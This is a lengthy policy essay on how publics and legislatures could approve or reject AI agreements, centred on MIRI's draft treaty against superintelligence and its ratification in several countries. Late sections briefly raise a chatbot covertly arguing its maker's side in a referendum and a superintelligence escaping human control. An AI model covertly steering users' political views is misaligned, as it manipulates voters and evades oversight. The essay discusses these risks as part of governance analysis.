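Calder's voters had a treaty text that they could reject. Commitments on AI have so far given people at home much less to approve or reject. One treaty is binding but sets no limit on how powerful AI systems may become. The American and Chinese leaders have made loose promises to each other. American towns have voted on data centers, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI models.

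### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada and Japan also took part in the negotiations.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) requires each party to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess risks and give people harmed by an AI system a way to seek a remedy. For other private companies, a party can either apply the treaty's rules or address the risks through other measures, but it must declare which it has chosen.

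The exemptions are wide. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. The treaty excludes national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a very large model in its own data center would probably fall under the research exemption until it released the model. Parties must consider whether to ban particular uses of AI, but each decides for itself.

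The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* on the Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, then made the final decision. This was a respectable form of approval for fairly modest obligations, since voters can remove members of the Parliament, and those members had a finished text to read and could have refused it.

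The EU joined the convention in its own name. The Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no separate signatures by Germany, France, Ireland or Denmark, so their parliaments had no treaty to approve. No regional parliament could hold out for better terms the way Wallonia's did over the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In mid-June 2026 the Dutch database still listed no date for entry into force.

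### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both accounts describe, in nearly the same words, plans for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But the American account calls the technology "super intelligence" while the Chinese one calls it AI, even though the White House list of results, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces, includes an agreement between the leaders to use the new term.

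Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The dialogue and the channel are best classed as political commitments, which are not legally binding. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before anyone could use the channel, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other.

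The United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement included this point. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will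 Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

An oral agreement can bind a state if the speaker intends to bind it and the promise is reasonably clear. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given in conversation. A television interview in which one side describes what both sides think meets neither condition, so the arrangement between Trump and Xi on military AI is only a political understanding. It is also a weak one, because neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

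Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. For now this is a plan to negotiate, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

None of these understandings needed a vote in either country. The American reporting law now covers significant political commitments, so Congress should eventually receive an account of the incident channel. The understanding on military AI may fall under the law's exception for commitments made under the Defense Department's authority. Even if it does not, members of Congress have no written text to check the interview against.

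### A request from senators and a set of company promises

The day before the September summit, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes the letter, in which the senators call for oversight of models, human control over autonomous systems and technical means of verifying that both countries comply.

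The timing was sensible because the two governments had not yet agreed on a text. But the letter was only a request to negotiate, so a senator who signed it could still reject the result. Seventeen senators are half the number needed to block a treaty and about a quarter of the number needed to approve one.

AI companies made the promises in the White House accord of September 2026, and no other state is a party to it, so it is neither a treaty nor a political commitment between governments. Because the companies' managers answer to owners and boards, the accord provides very little evidence of what the public has agreed to. China also could not hold the United States to it.

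### The data center votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the results collected by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
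| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval of projects or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |
| Rezoning, permission to build or terms for a developer | 6 | Failed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Failed |

Opponents of data centers won on 40 of 41 proposals. They passed 27 of the 28 proposals for limits and defeated all 13 in favour of data centers.

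News reports gave different numbers, mostly because they counted different things. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reported about two dozen successes, but counted only proposed restrictions that seemed to be passing on the first returns. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) used a different tracker and reported that at least 33 places had already voted to keep data centers out. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* cited an analysis by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, which keeps its own list, that counted at least 45 measures. Mother Jones wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned data centers or halted planned ones. That is wrong, since only 20 of the 41 measures were bans or moratoriums, and 9 of the others were not binding.

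*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 up to 13 November went against data centers. On 1 December, about 65 percent of roughly 1,000 voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two more measures, which provide bonds and tax relief for a $6.6 billion project, according to WKNO's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). With these included, 46 of 49 measures have gone against data centers. Voters in Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, are due to decide two further measures later in December.

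### What a town authorizes

The binding measures are good examples of popular authorization on a small scale. Voters knew roughly what they were deciding, they could refuse, and the result became law. Some measures also gave voters a say in later decisions. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for very large developments, which works much like a mandatory referendum. One Kansas measure bans water-intensive data centers for ten years, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

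Officials and judges could still decide whether a vote took place. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned for a referendum on a data center ordinance they thought too weak. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding the vote, and the mayor said the council could pass it again at its next meeting. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters had no right to a referendum on tax relief for a data center. A proposed statewide ban in Ohio on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures and did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

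A vote like this cannot authorize a treaty on AI. The US Constitution bars states, and therefore towns, from making treaties. More importantly, the voters were deciding about local data centers rather than an AI treaty. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* lists their main concerns as electricity demand, the size of the buildings, local incentives, the pace of approvals and having a say. Someone who wants a data center kept away from the local water supply may not mind a company training the same model in Texas. The common limit of 25 megawatts restricts the power supply of one site. It does not cap the total computation used to train a model, as a compute threshold would, because a company can spread training over several sites or run it for longer.

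A developer that one town rejects can also try the next. A treaty is supposed to prevent this between countries, so voters who approve one accept a limit on their own country in return for the same limit on others. None of the towns was offered such an exchange.

The two places that went against the trend show how much local terms matter. In Harwood, 325 people voted against extra review of large projects and 105 voted for it. The measure would not have stopped the data center already under construction there. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. A councilman feared the developer would take its project, and the tax revenue, out of the town if the measure passed. Even Michael Swartz, who had campaigned for the measure, said he would have voted No to the wording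 on the ballot. In Clarksville, the developer had given $150,000 to the local schools.

Still, many communities, including some that usually vote Republican, turned down investment that their own officials or the president wanted. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71 percent of voters refused to allow data centers on city land, although registered Republicans outnumber Democrats there by more than two to one. But Heath points out in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* that the same voters comfortably re-elected a mayor who was open to a data center. The November results don't show a mandate for strict AI policy in general.

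### What polls add

A national poll can include questions about AI itself, and a good sample represents the country better than a few dozen self-selected communities do, but its usefulness depends on how the questions are worded. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 72 percent of voters would oppose a new data center in their community. That question is similar to the one the towns answered and has just as little to do with a treaty.

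The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until developers have shown it to be safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 percent combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of a permanent one, who might vote differently on the same treaty.

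In spring 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. That is impressive agreement, particularly given the sponsor, but it is support for rules and not for a pause. Slower development is also a vague drawback, while a treaty would have specific ones, such as foreign inspectors in American data centers or the risk that China cheats.

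People answering a poll know that nothing will follow from their answers, and they have heard no campaign against the proposal. Irish opinion of the EU was broadly favourable before both the Nice and Lisbon referendums, yet voters rejected each treaty once. A poll can help a government decide whether to open negotiations or help a senator gauge how voters would react, but it cannot show that the public has accepted the text of an agreement.

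A citizens' assembly deals with part of this problem because its members have time to hear from experts and debate each other, so their conclusions are better informed than poll answers. In 2024 Belgium, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, brought together 60 people chosen by lot to discuss AI policy. But other citizens did not choose these members and could not remove them, and the panel's recommendations were only advisory.

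A statement that the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The one-sentence statement does not specify how to establish public buy-in, and a poll, a vote in Congress and a referendum could easily give different answers.

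## A binding limit on AI development put through each procedure

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed treaty against superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which makes it possible to work out how it would be approved or rejected under each country's procedure. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would make the agreement, and other countries would join later.

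The numbers in the draft are admittedly guesses, and negotiators would have to write much of the detail in annexes. No government has proposed the text and no court has considered anything quite like it, so any conclusion about how a country would have to approve it is inferred from how that country treats other treaties.

### What the draft requires

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs, and uses these compute thresholds:

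| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would begin below the amount of computation used to train models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running such models, but only on monitored chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

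The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the banned category, and each country would have to enact penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they work.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could order a "challenge inspection", which would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Because decisions require consensus, either member could block an inspection of its own territory, but no other country could.

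The Council could also amend any article, and the amendment would take effect as soon as its members agreed. Other parties could only make recommendations. A technical body under the Council could change the thresholds and the list of restricted research, subject to a veto by either member. In an emergency, the technical body's director could make such changes immediately, and they would last for thirty days.

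*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the danger of superintelligence, distributes this power differently. The treaty's council has 15 members and decides most questions by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change a threshold over American or Chinese objections. An amendment that the council recommends passes unless a country rejects it within 90 days, so even the smallest party has a veto.

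The November 2025 draft has no clause on ratification or entry into force. Negotiators would have to add one, or the treaty could not take effect until every negotiating state had consented. Under the draft, a country may withdraw on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must first give up or disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

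### The United States: votes, weapons and the need for legislation

If Democrats hold the expected 56 Senate seats and all vote Yes, the agreement would need 11 Republican votes to pass as a treaty. If it went to both houses instead, it would need a majority in the House and, because of the filibuster, four Republican votes in the Senate.

The president probably could not make this agreement alone, because it requires penalties for private researchers, orders to move privately owned chips, and money for an international body whose regular budget the United States and China would pay. Export control laws already restrict sharing some technology with foreigners, but they fall far short of a general ban on large training runs.

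It is less clear whether the arms control statute would apply. The statute covers only significant limits on American armed forces or armaments. Most of the affected training is commercial, and a language model is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. But the draft also covers military data centers, and its article on "protective actions" would let China attack a data center if it had credible evidence that an American company was about to build superintelligence there and other means had failed. The United States would have promised neither to treat a proportionate strike as aggression nor to retaliate.

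The statute probably applies to an agreement with those terms, but it would not require the president to use the Senate route, because an act of Congress also satisfies it.

Even after the Senate approved an AI agreement, Congress would have to pass a law to carry it out. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the act applying it to American industry until October 1998. An AI agreement would need a similar act to penalize forbidden training, let foreign inspectors into private buildings and compensate owners whose chips the government took.

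Neither a treaty nor a statute can override the Constitution's protection of speech, so the ban on teaching and publishing would face a serious challenge in court. Scher and colleagues point to a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

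### What the Sanders-Casar bill would authorize

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, no company could build advanced AI without a federal charter, and regulators could inspect its models and premises and question its employees. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

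The bill would therefore supply much of the domestic law that the MIRI draft needs, but the two don't match exactly. The bill's definition, as given in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covers any AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The MIRI draft uses computation as its measure instead, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A company could therefore obey one rule and break the other. The bill requires access for American regulators, so Congress would have to decide separately whether to admit Chinese inspectors.

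According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, which is an instruction to negotiate. A president might try to treat this as advance approval of an agreement, much as presidents have relied on the Foreign Assistance Act. But it would be very weak authority for such an important agreement, because the members voting for the bill would not have seen a threshold, an inspection clause or an article on military force.

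The bill is still in committee, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes, and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. Its sponsors will have a friendlier Congress if they reintroduce it, since Democrats take over both houses that month, but the bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before the bill was unveiled that he would not "stifle growth" in AI.

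### China and Britain

China would have to change its laws on research and computing, so the agreement would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, but the Party leadership would make the real decision beforehand. China's 1990 law on treaties requires amendments to follow the same procedure as the original treaty. On paper, China's representative on the Executive Council would have to go back to the Standing Committee before agreeing to rewrite an article. This requirement probably would not apply to a new threshold set by the technical body.

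If Britain joined, ministers would lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons might never vote on it. But members would probably vote on a bill to implement the treaty, because ministers cannot create new crimes by signing one.

Later amendments could bypass Parliament. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Commons block ratification, meaning a formal act by which Britain consents to be bound. An amendment agreed by the United States and China would bind Britain without any such act, so the Commons could not use that power to stop it.

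### Ireland and Denmark: a transfer of powers to two foreign governments

An Irish government could probably accept a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, enforced by Irish officials, with parliament's approval alone. In the *Pringle* case, the Supreme Court let the government take on ordinary obligations and join a body that carries out an agreed policy. Inspections alone are unlikely to require a referendum, since Ireland already admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention and held no referendum on that treaty.

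The power to give or refuse permission is more doubtful. A training run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s. A university lab in Dublin that wanted to train for longer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese official. Those officials would be making decisions about people in Ireland that Irish authorities normally make, although one could describe the officials as merely applying a policy that Ireland had accepted.

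The amendment clause would very likely make a referendum necessary, because the Executive Council could ban a new field of research or rewrite the rules on force without Ireland having a vote. Even on the looser reading of *Crotty* that *Pringle* allows, this hands over the power to make policy. Ireland would also have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against countries outside the agreement, which limits its foreign policy more tightly than the duty to consult that led to the referendum on the Single European Act.

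In Denmark, the technical body could order a company to pause a training run, and foreign inspectors could stop one from starting. Both powers look like transfers of authority under section 20 of the constitution, so the government would need the votes of 150 of the 179 members of parliament or a referendum.

But section 20 may not be enough. The Danish Supreme Court requires the approving law to specify the extent of a transfer of powers, and a power to amend every article has no specified extent. The section also refers to international authorities set up by agreement with other states, and a council made up of two foreign governments does not clearly fit that description. If a court accepted either objection, Denmark would have to amend its constitution before joining.

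For both countries, it is also unclear who would conclude the agreement. The EU has its own law on AI and joined the Council of Europe's convention in its own name, so it might have to be a party to this agreement too, at least for some of the obligations.

### Switzerland: probably an optional referendum

Because Switzerland would need a statute to carry out the agreement, 50,000 voters could demand a referendum on it. A referendum would be mandatory only if the coalition counted as a collective security organization or a supranational community. It arguably resembles the first because the parties would treat superintelligence anywhere as a threat to all of them and authorize force against it, and the second because inspectors could give or refuse permission directly to Swiss laboratories. But the coalition deals with only one technology and does not promise to defend its members against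 attack in general, so the referendum would probably be optional.

Parliament might well require a majority of the cantons anyway. The Federal Council accepts that Parliament may do so for a treaty that fundamentally reorients foreign policy. For a neutral country, promising not to impede air strikes on another state's data centers would surely be such a reorientation.

### The five questions applied

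| Country | Who could refuse the agreement | Who could refuse a later amendment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 senators, or a majority of the House if it went to both houses | The American representative on the Council |
| China | The Standing Committee, in practice the Party leadership | The Chinese representative and, on paper, the Standing Committee |
| Britain | The Commons, by objecting or by rejecting the bill | Nobody |
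| Ireland | Parliament, and probably the voters | Nobody |
| Denmark | Parliament, and the voters if fewer than 150 members approve | Nobody |
| Switzerland | Parliament, and the voters if enough of them ask | Nobody |

(A parliament could refuse to pass a law that an amendment required, but its country would then be in breach.)

Outside China, voters or politicians whom they can remove would make the original decision. The draft fails the test because its amendment clause would extend approval of the text to terms that nobody had yet written. American senators could partly fix this for themselves by consenting on condition that the American representative accept no amendment without a new vote, but a country with no seat on the Council could do nothing similar.

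A country could refuse to join, but parties could then sell it no AI chips without special permission. The same restriction covers all chips made with manufacturing processes of 28 nanometers or finer, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. An Irish voter told that a No vote means losing access to these would not have a very free choice, although the pressure is easier to defend if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes.

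A new majority could lawfully withdraw from the agreement, but withdrawal would not restore what the country had before it joined. The country would first have to disable the AI industry that the majority wanted to free from the limit. It could then compete in AI again only by rebuilding that industry under threat of attack.

### Thresholds that have to move

A legislature that approves a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is approving a number whose meaning changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If that continued, the limit that stopped the same models after five years would be:

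10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ = 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is below the level at which the draft begins any monitoring. The limit on unmonitored chips would shrink just as fast, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, and governments would then have to monitor consumers' computers. The main argument for restricting research is that slower progress in algorithms would let the thresholds stay where legislators had set them. The trend is also only an average. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone accounted for roughly two years of progress.

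Other parts of the text can also become outdated. The draft mostly does not restrict the use of existing models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that they could speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A treaty based on the 2025 assumptions would probably need an amendment already, and Scher and colleagues warn that controlling how people use models would be more invasive than controlling training.

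So some power to adjust the terms is unavoidable, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol have a comparable power over chemicals. But scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and publish their results, while the evidence for a new AI threshold might come from tests that only a few officials had seen.

### Verification that the public cannot check

The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, while other parties might receive a summary of its tests on new models. It could share the details more widely only if its director thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Military sites could have lighter inspections, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners.

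Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing inspection methods would help cheats, and companies would be reluctant to open their training data to inspectors who might leak it. But a member of the Danish parliament deciding whether to stay in the agreement could hardly tell whether it was working.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar duty of confidentiality and still publishes regular, detailed reports. An AI body could at least publish how many inspections it made, how many requests the Council refused and how many violations it found. Parliamentary committees with security clearance could see more, though other members would have to trust their conclusions.

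### Months to approve, hours to train

The argument for moving quickly is that competitors would not wait. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The Senate took eight months to approve New START, which was quick for an arms treaty, and Swiss voters may wait two years or more to decide on the EU package signed in March 2026.

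A slow approval could also set off a rush to train large models. The draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would apply only after entry into force, and companies could keep using models they had trained before then. Anyone who expected approval in a year would have a reason to train the largest possible model in the meantime. By the draft's figures, a data center with 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level in less than three hours. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which forbids a signatory to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it, might require governments to discourage such a rush, but it would give them no power over private companies.

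When a limit is urgent, a short pause under ordinary domestic law is better than skipping the vote. Governments often call treaties urgent, and if the limit took effect first, officials would have moved the chips and closed the laboratories by the time anyone voted. The pause would have a fixed end date and depend on the other country doing the same. In the United States it would need an act of Congress, which can pass quickly when both parties want it. Voters and legislators could then consider the permanent agreement without a race under way. The danger is that Congress might extend the pause repeatedly and never hold the promised vote.

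### People with no vote on the limit

If the United States and China brought the agreement into force by themselves, only Americans, about 4 percent of the world's population, could vote out anyone who had approved it. The agreement would still affect everyone else. A hospital in Kenya might wait longer for a better diagnostic system, although the draft allows specialized medical AI. A country that stayed out could face sabotage or air strikes. A government that used force would have to publish its reasons, and the Executive Council would review the attack, but the country under attack would have no seat on the council.

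The version with a 15-member council is fairer in this respect, because it has ten elected seats and a yearly conference of all parties. It would also be slower, and neither great power has an obvious reason to accept being outvoted on its own security. An independent panel that included members from countries outside the agreement could judge whether an attack had been justified, which would modestly improve the two-member Council.

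These people have no vote on the alternative either. If an American company builds a system that escapes control, Kenyans will be in as much danger as Californians.

### A campaign about AI, fought with AI

AI companies would have a great deal of money at stake in a referendum on the agreement, and some might spend on the Yes side. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council that their companies were prepared to slow down if safety required it. A limit that leaves existing models running but stops anyone from training better ones would also protect the companies already in the lead. Voters would have reason to be suspicious of company spending on either side.

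AI companies also make the chatbots that campaigns could use to persuade voters. A chatbot can answer each voter's doubts about a treaty, at any hour and for as long as the voter likes. A campaign could put one on every voter's phone for far less than door-to-door canvassing costs.

A more sinister possibility is that a chatbot people use for other things quietly argues for its maker's side. Users would have no particular reason to be on guard, and rival campaigners might never learn what it had told users.

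Even a small effect could matter in a close vote. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty with 49.3 percent in favour. If one voter in a hundred had switched from No to Yes, the treaty would have passed.

Open persuasion is easier to deal with, because opponents can answer it and both sides can use it. Many voters would never start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and those who did would also hear the other side. Open persuasion would be more worrying if one side had much better models, or if companies let their systems help only one campaign.

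Rules written for older campaigns don't deal with persuasion by chatbots. Ireland's McKenna judgment stops the government from spending public money on one side of a referendum, but it doesn't cover a company's chatbot. An electoral commission could ask each of the main chatbots the same questions about the referendum every week and publish the answers. That would catch a crude bias in what a system tells everyone, but not one that appeared only in long private conversations. A parliamentary vote would be less exposed to mass persuasion of this kind, but lobbyists would have far fewer people to convince.

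### Did anyone vote for unlimited development?

People who want explicit public approval for a limit can argue that a state should have to ask its people before it accepts such a limit to prevent a danger many of them doubt. Researchers could be punished for publishing ideas, foreign officials would enter private buildings, and governments would claim a right to bomb data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and opens some paths to authoritarian abuse. They expect that it might last for decades.

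The reply is that nobody asked the public about building superintelligence either. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, Bernie Sanders argues that the American people and people around the world must determine the future of humanity, not the owners of a few technology companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Scher and colleagues think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

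Americans elect Congress, and Congress could have restricted AI development but has not. That silence is a weak basis for claiming public approval, as it is even when a British treaty is ratified because Parliament did not object, and it gives people outside the United States no say at all. Free countries let people do whatever the law does not forbid, so nobody had to vote for the smartphone. That rule suits technologies whose harms a later law can correct, which would not be the case if superintelligence escaped human control.

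The reply is therefore right that going without a limit has no better democratic basis than imposing one. But the public has not thereby approved any particular limit, let alone the clause on military force. The lack of consent to either course is a reason to ask people, and to keep both courses open until they have answered. This favours a temporary pause, because a legislature can end one. A pause causes irreversible harm too, since some patients may die waiting for treatments that better AI would have found, and that harm grows the longer the pause lasts.

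### Repairing the draft

The most useful change would be to replace the Council's power to amend everything with a narrower one. Legislatures could approve the agreement once and allow the Council to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ FLOP to as little as 10²³. Raising the threshold, adding a field of banned research or changing the rules on force would require a new vote in each country. This would come much closer to meeting the German court's demand for a "sufficiently precise" programme and the Danish demand for a specified extent. It might also remove one of Ireland's reasons for a referendum.

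But if algorithms kept improving at the rate in the draft, the Council would use up its tenfold range in about two years. Legislatures would then have to widen the range, possibly while the danger was growing. A wider range at the start would last longer, but people would know less about what they were accepting in the original vote.

Legislatures could also review each change. Under the draft's emergency rule, a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council confirms it. A similar rule with a longer period, perhaps ninety days, would let national parliaments vote as well. The United States Congress would have to give its approval by passing a law. Requiring every parliament to agree would give each a veto over urgent safety measures. A more workable rule would let a stricter limit stand unless several parliaments objected, and require approval for a looser one. This rule favours caution,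 so people who think the danger is exaggerated could fairly object to it.

It makes more sense for the Council's delegated powers to expire while the basic ban continues. An expiry date for the whole agreement would be risky, because companies could stockpile chips and plans for the day it ended, and each government would suspect the others of preparing to race. The draft already calls for a review conference every three years, and parliaments could vote on renewing the powers just before each one. A parliament that was losing confidence in the Council could then take back the delegated powers without giving up the ban.

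Governments could also start with smaller commitments. MIRI describes a path that starts with joint declarations and communication channels, much like the plans that Presidents Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. It reaches binding limits only after both countries have tested ways to verify them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Legislators would find it easier to judge an inspection system that they had seen working. However, the early steps need no vote, and each would make the next harder to refuse, so parliaments would have to insist on voting before the first binding limit.

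Citizens' assemblies could help with the public's lack of knowledge. In Ireland, an assembly of citizens chosen by lot spent months considering abortion before the 2018 referendum. A similar group could question supporters and critics of an AI limit while negotiators were still writing the annexes, and ask for changes before the text was final. Its members could judge well what risks are worth taking and how much secrecy is tolerable, but they would be much less able to choose between limits of 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Whoever picked the experts who advised them would also have considerable influence over them.
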